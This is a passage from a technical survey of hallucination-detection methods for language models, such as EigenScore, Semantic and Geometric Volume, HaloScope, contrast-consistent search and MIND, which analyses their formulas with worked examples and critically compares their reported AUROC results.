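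Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, measure the region that the answers occupy. They fit a few extreme points, called archetypes, so that weighted averages of the archetypes reproduce the answer embeddings as closely as possible. Then they take the convex hull of the archetypes, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. With *d* as the dimension of the hull, the score is

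Geometric Volume = (1/*d*) log(volume of hull + ε)

Phillips and colleagues prove that the log volume is an upper bound on the differential entropy of any distribution inside the hull. Only a uniform distribution reaches this bound, so the bound doesn't reflect how often the model gives each answer. They also prove that the hull fits more tightly than the box-like shape used in Semantic Volume. A box built on the same *m* edges has *m*! times the volume. But this factor is the same for every question with the same number of archetypes, so it cannot by itself improve the ranking of questions. Any gain in AUROC must come from something else, such as how the archetypes are fitted.

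### What the formulas do with repeated answers

These formulas treat repeated answers differently, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model gives four answers, each with an embedding of length 1 that lies along a coordinate axis. Two answers have the same embedding if they agree and perpendicular embeddings if they disagree.

| Four answers | Log determinant | Effective rank | Radial Dispersion Score |
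|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | −2.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Split 3–1 | −1.38 | 1.93 | 3 |
| Split 2–2 | −1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| All different | 0.00 | 4 | 6 |

The log determinant column uses EigenScore's formula without centering, with α at 0.001 and base-10 logarithms. In the 3–1 split, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues of 3, 1, 0 and 0. After adding α, their logarithms are 0.477, 0.000, −3 and −3, which average −1.38. The singular values are 1.73 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.634 and 0.366, which give an entropy of 0.657 and an effective rank of 1.93. The centroid has coordinates 0.75 and 0.25. Three answers are at a distance of 0.5 from it and the fourth is at 1.5, so the distances sum to 3.

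Going from a 3–1 split to a 2–2 split raises the log determinant or the effective rank by about 2% of its range, but raises the Radial Dispersion Score by 17% of its range. The difference grows with more samples. If *n* of *K* samples give one answer and *K* − *n* give another, the Radial Dispersion Score is proportional to *n*(*K* − *n*)/*K*. With ten samples and perpendicular embeddings, an even split scores 2.8 times as high as a nine-to-one split, while the effective rank only goes from 1.75 to 2. A model that divides evenly between two answers is less sure than one that gives a different answer once in ten tries, but the log determinant and the effective rank are only slightly higher for the even split.

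The hull is also unaffected by how many answers fall on each point, so the 3–1 and 2–2 splits both give a line of length 1.41. Frequency can matter a little when there are fewer archetypes than different answers, because the fit then has to compromise between the answers.

One remedy is to add a term for how often each answer occurs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* adds a multiple of the average of 1 − *p*ᵢ to the log determinant, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to answer *i*. This average estimates the chance that two answers drawn at random will differ. If the probabilities match the proportions in the toy case, the average is 0, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75 in the four rows.

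The trace of the covariance matrix is a much simpler measure and has the same four values. It is the average squared straight-line distance of the embeddings from their centroid *ū*. For vectors of length 1, it equals 1 − ‖*ū*‖², or one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers. It is therefore the embedding version of lexical similarity, with cosines in place of word overlap. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) models the embeddings with a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere. In the standard fit, the estimated concentration depends only on the length of *ū*, so it would rank questions just as the trace does.

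The trace is also more sensitive to differences in meaning than EigenScore. LLaMA-7B's answers split 8–2 between "California" and "california" in one case and 9–1 between two singers in another. EigenScore was only 0.04 lower for the first split, although the cosine similarity was about 0.93 between the two spellings and 0.55 between the two singers. With those cosines and vectors of equal length, the effective rank would be 1.47 for the spellings and 1.68 for the singers. The trace would be 0.022 for the spellings and more than three times as large, 0.081, for the singers.

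Nguyen and colleagues prefer absolute distances to the trace because the trace reaches its maximum of 1 whenever opposing groups of answers cancel out and leave the centroid at zero. They say their score stays sensitive to disagreement there. But when the centroid is zero, their score is just the sum of the absolute values of the embeddings' coordinates, which depends on how the embeddings are oriented relative to the axes, not on how much they conflict. Orientation also affects the score when the centroid isn't zero. Turning both embeddings in the 2–2 split by 45 degrees lowers the score from 4 to 2.83, although the angle between them is unchanged.

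The case may also be rare. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in correct answers and used a sentence encoder to compare each altered answer with the original. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, so the embeddings of contradictory sentences on the same topic pointed in nearly the same direction.

### Effective rank against EigenScore

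*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* compares the detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each detector used ten samples per question at temperature 1, and effective rank and EigenScore both used the last token's state from the middle layer. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets. Answers were counted as correct based on word overlap.

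| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Effective rank beat EigenScore in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the margin was tiny, at most 0.009. The toy case suggests this may be because both measures respond mainly to new directions and hardly at all to frequency. Effective rank also beat semantic entropy in nine of the 12 combinations. Two of its three losses were on SQuAD, and the paper suggests that internal states track uncertainty less reliably in reading comprehension than in recall. That would make the original EigenScore results hard to explain, because EigenScore had its clearest leads there on the datasets with passages.

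### Can one answer be enough?

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so the same paper also tested a measure of spread within a single response. It computed the effective rank of Llama-2-7b-chat's hidden states over every set of three consecutive layers, then averaged the results. The average was about 1.9, out of a possible 3, for nearly every response. Used to detect hallucinations, it had an AUROC of about 0.57, barely better than chance.

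The paper offers a theoretical reason for this failure. It splits the variance of a hidden state *h* into two parts:

Var(*h*) = E[Var(*h* | θ)] + Var(E[*h* | θ])

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The first part is the randomness that remains when the parameters are fixed, which comes from sampling tokens. The second part is the variation among parameter settings that would fit the training data about equally well. It represents missing knowledge, which is what a hallucination detector must detect. The argument is that the first part obscures the second, so several samples are needed to reveal the missing knowledge.

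This depends on two assumptions. One is that training has narrowed the plausible parameter settings to a small region, which keeps the second part small. The other is that each layer amplifies small differences in its input, so the randomness of early tokens builds up. The paper describes both only as tendencies and notes that residual connections and layer normalization, two standard components of these models, limit the amplification. It therefore concludes only that randomness "may dominate" and does not measure either part.

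Even if both assumptions hold, the conclusion about sampling does not follow from the equation. A deployed model has one fixed setting of θ, so ten answers from it vary only through random token choice. They measure the first part of the equation but don't directly measure the second. Inferring missing knowledge from that variation still requires the consistency hypothesis, that a model's answers vary when it is guessing. The failed experiment shows that variation between neighboring layers is a poor way to find the necessary information in a single response. It does not show that the information is absent, and supervised probes routinely do much better with one response.

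### Results for the text-based measures

*Semantic Volume* reports a larger improvement over semantic entropy. It was tested on 5,000 TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, half right and half wrong, with 20 more answers sampled for each question. Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 0.797, against 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. The comparison did not include EigenScore. The encoder had 1.5 billion parameters, more than the model being tested, though the paper found little benefit from larger encoders. The threshold for yes-or-no classification was fitted to 100 labeled answers. When no labels are available, the paper suggests using the median score as the cutoff, which in effect assumes that half of the answers are wrong.

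The same formula can also measure whether a question is ambiguous when it is applied to 20 paraphrases of the question instead of 20 answers. On 3,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, it had an F1 score of 0.691 (F1 combines the share of ambiguous questions found with the share of flags that are correct). That was the best score in the paper's comparison, but calling every question ambiguous would score 0.667.

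Semantic Volume's lead over semantic entropy disappeared when Phillips and colleagues tested both methods on four other models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy beat Semantic Volume by 0.007 to 0.042 with every model. The researchers also used one set of science questions and two sets of medical questions. Across all 16 combinations of dataset and model, the average AUROC was 0.714 for Geometric Volume, 0.696 for semantic entropy, 0.688 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.662 for Semantic Volume.

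Geometric Volume matched or beat Semantic Volume in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but beat semantic entropy in only ten. It beat semantic entropy on all four datasets with GPT-4o mini, but on only one with Qwen3-8b. Some differences between models were much larger than those between detectors. For example, asking the model about its own answer had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.860 with Qwen3-8b and 0.582 with Llama-3.1-8b.

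The measures so far give each batch of answers a single score. Phillips and colleagues also score each answer separately, by how isolated it is from its neighbors, how far it lies from the batch average, and how much it depends on archetypes that the other answers rarely use. Choosing the least suspicious answer lowered the hallucination rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by between 2 and 31 percentage points. These tests included only questions where the batch contained both right and wrong answers. The exception was Qwen3-8b on TriviaQA, where the batch usually contained very few right answers when the default answer was wrong.

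Nguyen and colleagues compared the Radial Dispersion Score with nine other detectors on two sets of science questions, SciQ and the graduate-level GPQA, and two sets of arithmetic problems, using ten samples per question. Averaged over the four datasets and four models, the score had an AUROC of 0.797 when weighted by probability and 0.789 when unweighted. Replacing absolute distances with straight-line ones gave 0.782. The trace, computed from the same sentence embeddings, gave 0.776. The unweighted score therefore improved on the trace by about 0.01, and weighting added about another 0.01.

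On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, an even simpler detector matched the weighted Radial Dispersion Score. It reports the share of samples that differ from the most common answer. Both had an average AUROC of 0.895 over the four models. Counting works on SVAMP because numbers repeat exactly. Embeddings help most when answers can agree without matching word for word, as on GPQA, where the answers are free text and the count averaged 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the weighted score.

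### Do hidden states add anything to the text?

In the same experiment, the trace of the sentence embeddings outperformed EigenScore on hidden states by a much larger margin. Over the 12 combinations for which Nguyen and colleagues report EigenScore on hidden states, its AUROC averaged 0.636, while the trace averaged 0.782 and was higher in ten of them. The sentence embeddings came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public model that produces vectors of 384 numbers. Two larger encoders did slightly worse on GPQA.

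Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was set up. Nguyen and colleagues define EigenScore as the trace of the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Chen and colleagues published it as a log determinant, and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives the same formula. If Nguyen and colleagues' code uses the trace, their result is weak evidence about EigenScore itself, but it is a clean comparison of hidden states with sentence embeddings. The choice of token could also matter, because one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, often keeps writing after it has answered.

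Hoche and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They split each detector of this kind into a rule for comparing two answers and a formula for summarizing the comparisons, then changed one while keeping the other fixed. They tested three text-only models and three that also take images, with three datasets for each type. Their summary formula divides the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix by their sum and takes the entropy of the result. It is closely related to effective rank, but without the square roots. In the toy case, it equals the entropy over groups of answers, so it does take frequency into account.

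With this formula, hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.64 and a general sentence encoder had 0.68. The encoder scored higher on all three picture datasets. Neither source of vectors was clearly better on the text datasets, where hidden states scored higher on HotpotQA (0.720 against 0.707) and WebQuestions (0.602 against 0.554) but much lower on TriviaQA (0.658 against 0.785).

Hidden states and the general encoder both have trouble telling facts apart. The hidden states had an average cosine of 0.87 for contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". A hidden state helps the model predict the next token, and the likely next tokens after "is the capital" are much the same for either city. The general encoder responds mostly to the shared topic, as its cosine of 0.91 showed. Models trained to judge implication, which semantic entropy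 relies on, made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length.

Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder for the purpose. They drew several answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and had a second model mark each one right or wrong against a reference. Training pulled right answers to the same question together and pushed wrong ones away from them. For a right answer *a*, another right answer *b* and a wrong answer *w*, the loss was

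max(0, cos(*a*, *w*) − cos(*a*, *b*) + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the two right answers are at least 0.2 more similar to each other than to the wrong one. With this encoder, the eigenvalue formula reached an average AUROC of 0.76. The training used none of the test questions or test models. But the encoder was trained on answers marked right or wrong, so the detector is not strictly label-free.

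Most of the gain from training the encoder came from including wrong answers to the same question. The AUROC was 0.759 with them, 0.705 with answers to unrelated questions in their place, and 0.650 with only pairs of right answers, which was worse than the untrained encoder's 0.679. The encoder measures whether two answers agree, whether or not they are true. It gave a similarity of 0.975 to two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France and 0.980 to two naming Madrid. If a language model repeated the same wrong answer across samples, the encoder would therefore rate those answers as consistent, as every other measure of spread does.

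Once the comparisons were good, the choice of summary formula made little difference. The eigenvalue entropy and two entropies computed from a graph of the answers all scored between 0.756 and 0.759. Entropy over discrete groups was lower, at about 0.725. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports similar evidence for models that handle audio as well as text. Semantic Volume and a straight-line version of the Radial Dispersion Score, computed from the same embeddings, both averaged about 0.60, within 0.002 of each other. On the audio questions both reached about 0.67, while counting the most common answer did worse than chance.

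Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors, including EigenScore, on 17 datasets under one protocol. They found that detectors with access to a model's internals can score higher than the rest, but do not always do so. This leaves open whether hidden states contain additional information that a formula for spread misses.

Labels allow a more direct test of that, because a trained classifier can pick out whatever information is useful. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first trained a classifier on the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples, then added hidden states and measured the change in AUROC. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about computer security.

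In one task, the models had to recall the official identifiers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, and the classifier had to spot invented ones. Using hidden states alone, it had an AUROC of 0.944 for Qwen and 0.915 for Llama. Without them, it had 0.989 and 0.971, and adding them raised those figures by only 0.002 and 0.004. There was little room for improvement because the identifier itself was almost enough to tell whether it was invented, and the same identifiers could appear in training and testing.

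Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions, with gains of 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but Llama also wrote an explanation, which the first version of the classifier did not use. Including the full response cut Llama's gain to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052), so about a third of the original gain came from information already in the text.

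## How can unlabeled generations be used to train a detector?

HaloScope, the method of Du and colleagues, trains its classifier on unlabeled generations, using pseudo-labels computed from their hidden states. By contrast, the classifiers that showed how much information hidden states add beyond the text needed labeled answers.

### How HaloScope labels its own training data

The model first writes one answer to each question in the pool, choosing the most probable answer instead of sampling. The program then feeds the question and answer back through the model and keeps the last token's hidden state from one layer. Du and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that target common misconceptions. They set aside a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for tuning, which left a pool of 512 answers.

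Next, the program computes the average embedding of the whole pool and subtracts it from each embedding. A singular value decomposition of the centered table gives a list of perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, each with a singular value σ. The square of σ is the sum of all the answers' squared projections onto that direction, and *v*₁ is the direction for which this sum is largest. Each answer *i*, with centered embedding *f*ᵢ, then gets a score from the top *k* directions:

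ζᵢ = (1/*k*) Σⱼ σⱼ (*f*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)²

Answers that score above a cut-off *T* get the pseudo-label "hallucinated", and the rest get "true". The program then trains a two-layer neural network with 1,024 hidden units to predict the pseudo-labels from the embeddings. For a new answer, the network takes one embedding and returns a truthfulness score between 0 and 1.

EigenScore also decomposes a table of embeddings, but its table holds ten answers to the same question, while HaloScope's holds one answer to each of several hundred questions. A high HaloScope score therefore means that an answer is unusual compared with the others in the table, whether or not the model would repeat it. In principle, this lets HaloScope flag an error that the model makes every time.

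The network detected hallucinations better than the score ζ did on all four datasets that Du and colleagues tried with LLaMA-2-7b-chat. Training also helped when the pseudo-labels came from another method. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.622 when used directly, and a network trained on its pseudo-labels had 0.660. With HaloScope's own pseudo-labels, the network reached 0.786. These figures still depend on some labels, because the researchers chose the layer, *k* and *T* using the 100 labeled tuning questions.

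### What happens when half the answers are false?

Du and colleagues assume that most answers in the pool are true and that the false ones lie farther from its center. If true and false answers form separate clusters, the false ones lie farther from the center only when most answers are true.

Suppose ten answers lie on a line, with eight true ones at 0 and two false ones at 10. Their average is 2, so centering moves the true answers to −2 and the false ones to 8. The squared projections are 4 and 64, and labeling answers false when they score above a cut-off between those values gets every answer right. If seven of the ten are false instead, the average is 7, which puts the true answers at −7 and the false ones at 3. The squared projections are then 49 and 9, so the same rule with a cut-off between these values gets every answer wrong.

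In general, if a share *p* of the answers is false and the clusters are a distance *D* apart, the average lies *pD* from the true cluster and (1 − *p*)*D* from the false one. The squared projections of true and false answers are therefore in the ratio

*p*² : (1 − *p*)²

The two are equal when half the answers are false, and true answers score higher when more than half are.

Real clusters overlap, which makes the problem worse. Suppose each cluster is bell-shaped along the line, with the centers *d* standard deviations apart. The AUROC of the squared projection is then

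Φ(*a*) Φ(*b*) + (1 − Φ(*a*)) (1 − Φ(*b*)), with *a* = *d*/√2 and *b* = (1 − 2*p*) *d*/√2

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table uses *d* = 1.5.

| Share of false answers | Squared distance from the average, true : false | AUROC of the squared projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 : 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 : 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 : 0.25 | 0.50 |
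| 0.7 | 0.49 : 0.09 | 0.38 |

Without squaring, the projection would have an AUROC of 0.86 in every row, provided someone knew which end of the line corresponded to false answers. Squaring removes the information about which side of the average an answer is on. When 30% of the answers are false and the cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, 55% of the answers pseudo-labeled "hallucinated" are true.

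False answers can make up nearly half of a model's answers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) counted 370 false answers among 817 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to TruthfulQA, a share of 0.45. With that share and the same overlap, the squared projection would have an AUROC of 0.53.

The score can also work when true and false answers have the same center but false ones scatter more widely. If they scatter twice as widely, the squared projection has an AUROC of (2/π) arctan 2, or about 0.70, whatever the share of false answers. HaloScope's good results could come from this difference in scatter, from a low share of errors, or from both. Du and colleagues show that the scores of true and false answers separate reasonably well on one dataset, but they do not test which explanation holds.

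Later studies that compare against HaloScope use labels to set the direction of its score. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026), which trains its own detector on unlabeled answers, uses a validation set to choose HaloScope's cut-off, its number of directions and whether a high score means false or true. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues choose the number of directions and the sign that give the best AUROC on labeled training answers. They then try 17 cut-offs and keep the one whose classifier agrees best with the same labels. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes HaloScope as principal component analysis followed by logistic regression, trained on about 17,000 responses, and doesn't mention pseudo-labels. The results these studies report for HaloScope are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work without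 labels.

### The original results

The table shows the AUROC that Du and colleagues reported in 2024 for LLaMA-2-7b-chat. TyDi QA is a reading-comprehension set. Contrast-consistent search is an older unsupervised method, trained here on the same generated answers as HaloScope.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
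| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.557 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.444 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.717 | 0.464 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |

HaloScope's AUROC was more than 0.1 higher than the next-best method's on TruthfulQA and TyDi QA, but less than 0.02 higher on TriviaQA and CoQA, where lexical similarity came second. HaloScope also led on two other tasks with the same family of models. Its AUROC was 0.794 on machine-written biographies, against 0.768 for contrast-consistent search, and 0.758 on summaries, against 0.714.

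HaloScope's lead over EigenScore depends on how answers are labeled as correct, which the main results did with BLEURT. When Du and colleagues used ROUGE-L instead, the lead in AUROC on TruthfulQA shrank from 0.267 to 0.069, because EigenScore rose from 0.519 to 0.673 and HaloScope fell to 0.742.

The TruthfulQA figure is also uncertain by a few hundredths. A different random split of the questions gave 0.764. With smaller pools, the AUROC was 0.733 for 100 answers, 0.761 for 200, 0.730 for 400 and 0.755 for 500, compared with 0.786 for the full 512. Twelve more answers are very unlikely to raise the AUROC by 0.03, so much of the variation is probably noise. Du and colleagues conclude that performance falls slightly with fewer answers, but the results could also mean that 200 answers work almost as well as 500.

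They also tested whether the directions carry over from one dataset to another. With directions computed from TriviaQA answers, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA, close to the original 0.786. But it still used those directions to score the TruthfulQA pool and trained the network on the resulting pseudo-labels, so the experiment does not show how well a finished detector would work on questions unlike its training data. Du and colleagues list sensitivity to large differences between the pool and the test data as a weakness of the method.

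### Truth may not be what varies most

A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the answers vary most, whatever the cause. If the pool covers several subjects or mixes long and short answers, the top directions can mostly reflect those differences.

Suppose 80% of the questions are about history and 20% about chemistry, and the embeddings of the two subjects are 10 units apart along one axis. A fifth of the answers in each subject are false, and falsehood moves an embedding by 2 units along a second axis. The variance is 16 along the subject axis and 0.64 along the truth axis, so *v*₁ is the subject axis. After centering, every history answer has a squared projection of 4 onto it, and every chemistry answer has 64. With *k* = 1, HaloScope would label all the chemistry answers as hallucinations and all the history answers as true, and the classifier trained on those labels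 would learn to recognize chemistry.

Adding the second direction barely changes this, because the score multiplies each squared projection by the direction's singular value. The squared projections onto direction *j* add up to σⱼ² over the pool, so the direction contributes σⱼ³ to the total score, up to a constant factor. In the example, the subject axis has five times the singular value of the truth axis and contributes 125 times as much. Increasing *k* can't remove the problem, because the top direction is always included. When Du and colleagues left out the multiplication by σⱼ, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.786 to 0.772, so the leading directions seem to have been useful, at least in that pool.

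Such a detector could still do well in a test. If the model makes more mistakes in chemistry than in history, a detector that only recognizes chemistry questions will have an AUROC above 0.5 on a test set with the same mix of subjects, but it won't help anyone decide which chemistry answers to trust.

### How much of the variance is due to truth?

Lee and colleagues measured how hidden states separate true answers from false ones when the labels are known. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply both correct and incorrect text, which the models read but did not write.

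The mean shift δ is the vector from the average embedding of the true answers to the average embedding of the false ones. Projecting each answer's embedding onto δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. Logistic regression on all the coordinates, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, averaged 0.952. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in every combination, so allowing a curved boundary made little difference.

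Explaining the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 does not require a second kind of signal. If the groups are bell-shaped and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group, the best linear direction is Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to directions in which answers vary for other reasons. Σ is hard to estimate with thousands of coordinates, but a standard method that stabilizes the estimate raised the AUROC to 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap.

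Lee and colleagues put more emphasis on the drop in ordinary logistic regression's AUROC, from 0.928 to 0.499, when they removed the component along δ from every embedding. They take this as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary, but the same thing would happen with any data. Removing δ gives the two groups the same average. The slope of the logistic regression loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the groups' averages, so it becomes zero. Zero weights therefore minimize the loss, which has no other minimum, and the best linear classifier gives every answer the same score. The 0.834 from a single direction and the neural network's failure to improve on a linear classifier are better evidence for a mean shift.

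Because δ accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, a method that ranks directions by variance, as HaloScope does, would not necessarily place it near the top. Lee and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA by limiting the directions available to a classifier trained with labels. Its AUROC was 0.795 with the five directions of greatest variance and 0.926 with five directions chosen by partial least squares to separate true from false. The 100 directions of greatest variance gave 0.925, so they contain nearly all the signal, but much of it lies outside the top five. A classifier with labels can find the useful directions among the hundred, but HaloScope has no labels, and its experiments cover only values of *k* from 1 to 10.

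HaloScope had an average AUROC of 0.606 in this comparison, and INSIDE, the parent method of EigenScore, had 0.565. Lee and colleagues caution that methods designed for a model's own output are outside their intended setting here. Pairing correct answers with incorrect ones also makes about half the answers false, which seems to be another handicap given the arithmetic of the squared projection.

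The mean shift may differ in a model's own answers. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues computed δ from the prepared answers and used it to score answers the model generated. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and δ was almost perpendicular to the generated answers' mean shift (a cosine of −0.095). The test does not show how large the generated answers' mean shift is, or how much of the variance it explains, which is what matters for HaloScope.

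Lee and colleagues also argue that true and false answers differ in their averages but not in their spread, because the largest eigenvalues of the two groups have a correlation above 0.96. But correlation ignores scale, so it would be just as high if the false answers were spread twice as widely in every direction. That is the case in which a squared projection works regardless of what share of the answers are false.

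Mixing datasets is also difficult because their mean shifts point in different directions. The average cosine similarity between the shifts of different datasets was 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA split by question category. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination correspond to different directions. *FLaG* (2026) likewise treats hallucinations as a mixture of several failure mechanisms and tries to discover the groups during training. If hallucinations do differ in this way, a decomposition cannot find a single truth direction in a varied pool.

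### Contrast-consistent search

Comparing two answers to the same question can reduce the influence of its subject. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and feed both versions to the model. They subtract the average "Yes" embedding from each "Yes" embedding, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the final word.

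A linear probe then turns each embedding into a probability that the statement is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version, training minimizes the average over questions of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 every time. The second term adds a penalty of 0.25 for that output and is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. To answer a question, the program averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5.

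The loss does not determine which end of the scale means true, because a probe that gives every true statement a probability of 0 and every false one a probability of 1 also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues evaluated both interpretations against the test labels and reported the better one, though they also outline a way to choose without labels. The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with their outputs adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%.

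*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss can be zero for a probe that does not track truth. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions chemistry. A probe that outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for the rest, has zero loss because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express this function or that training will find it.

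Their experiments show that training sometimes finds a feature other than the correct answer. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on the unaltered prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra word. Principal component analysis and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 probes trained with contrast-consistent search, some of them perfectly. Similarly, when the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

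The banana prompts are artificial, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues admit, but they are still relevant to HaloScope because its centered decomposition is the same operation as principal component analysis. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also cite an analysis that found the top principal component of the "Yes" minus "No" differences to be 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the weakness in terms of salience. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the method then treats the next most prominent one as knowledge.

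### Using existing text as an answer key

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States of Large Language Models* (Su, Wang et al., 2024) introduces MIND, which labels generations by comparing them with Wikipedia articles instead of using the shape of the embeddings. MIND cuts an article off just before a randomly chosen name or other entity, somewhere after the first sentence. The model continues the text, and MIND keeps the continuation up to the end of its first sentence. MIND labels the continuation "not hallucinated" if it begins with the original entity and "hallucinated" if the entity does not appear in it.

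If an article is cut off after "Marie Curie was born in", the continuation "Warsaw" would be labeled correct and "Paris" a hallucination. But "1867" would also be labeled a hallucination, although it is true. The labels are noisy, but they depend on a source outside the model, so a common error that the model repeats every time would still be labeled a hallucination as long as the article has the fact right.

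The classifier is a four-layer network that reads the last token's hidden state from the last layer. It was right about 72% of the time on held-out continuations labeled by the same rule, and training on more than about 4,000 examples did not help.

Su and colleagues tested MIND on sentences from six models that human annotators had checked against Wikipedia and web searches. MIND's scores had an average correlation of 0.49 with the human labels, compared with 0.37 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT. MIND took 0.05 seconds per response, compared with 15.3 seconds for that version of SelfCheckGPT. Like the training data, the test texts were continuations of Wikipedia articles, though of different ones, so the result may not hold for other kinds of question.

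The classifier also needs to be trained on text from the model it will monitor. For LLaMA-2-chat-7B, the correlation was 0.49 after training on the model's own continuations and 0.24 after training on text written by OPT. In Du and colleagues' HaloScope experiments, contrast-consistent search also did better on TruthfulQA when trained on the model's answers (AUROC 0.680) than on human-written ones (0.613).

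### Adding a few labels

HaloScope cannot learn the direction of falsehood or the share of false answers from the unlabeled pool alone, but a small number of labeled answers can settle both. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets, plus 100 labeled questions for tuning. The method is meant as a successor to HaloScope, and the two papers share authors.

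It trains a single vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, and adds it to the hidden states of every token at one layer while the model rereads a finished answer. The later layers then process the altered states. Training adjusts the vector so that, at the last layer, the labeled true answers gather around one prototype and the false ones around another. The model's own parameters stay the same. If *r* is the last token's final embedding, scaled to length 1, and μ is a prototype, the probability that the answer is true is

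exp(κ μ_true · *r*) / [exp(κ μ_true · *r*) + exp(κ μ_false · *r*)]

where κ controls how sharply the probability changes between the prototypes.

The program first uses the unlabeled pool in the second stage, when it assigns pseudo-labels to all the answers at once with a method called optimal transport. This method matches answers to nearby prototypes while requiring the overall share of false answers to equal the share among the labeled ones. The program then adds the 128 answers whose pseudo-labels have the highest confidence to the labeled answers and trains the vector again.

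With LLaMA-3.1-8B, the method had an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA, against 0.706 for HaloScope. Most of that gain came from the first stage, which reached 0.809 without the unlabeled answers. Adding them raised the AUROC by another 0.033 on TruthfulQA and by 0.032 to 0.049 on the other three datasets. Park and colleagues found that without the vector, the prototypes separated true from false answers hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.522, and adding pseudo-labels did not help.

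Using more of the unlabeled pool sometimes made the detector worse. On TriviaQA, 89% of the 128 pseudo-labels were correct and the AUROC was 0.840. With the largest selection that Park and colleagues tried, 87% were correct and the AUROC fell to 0.810.

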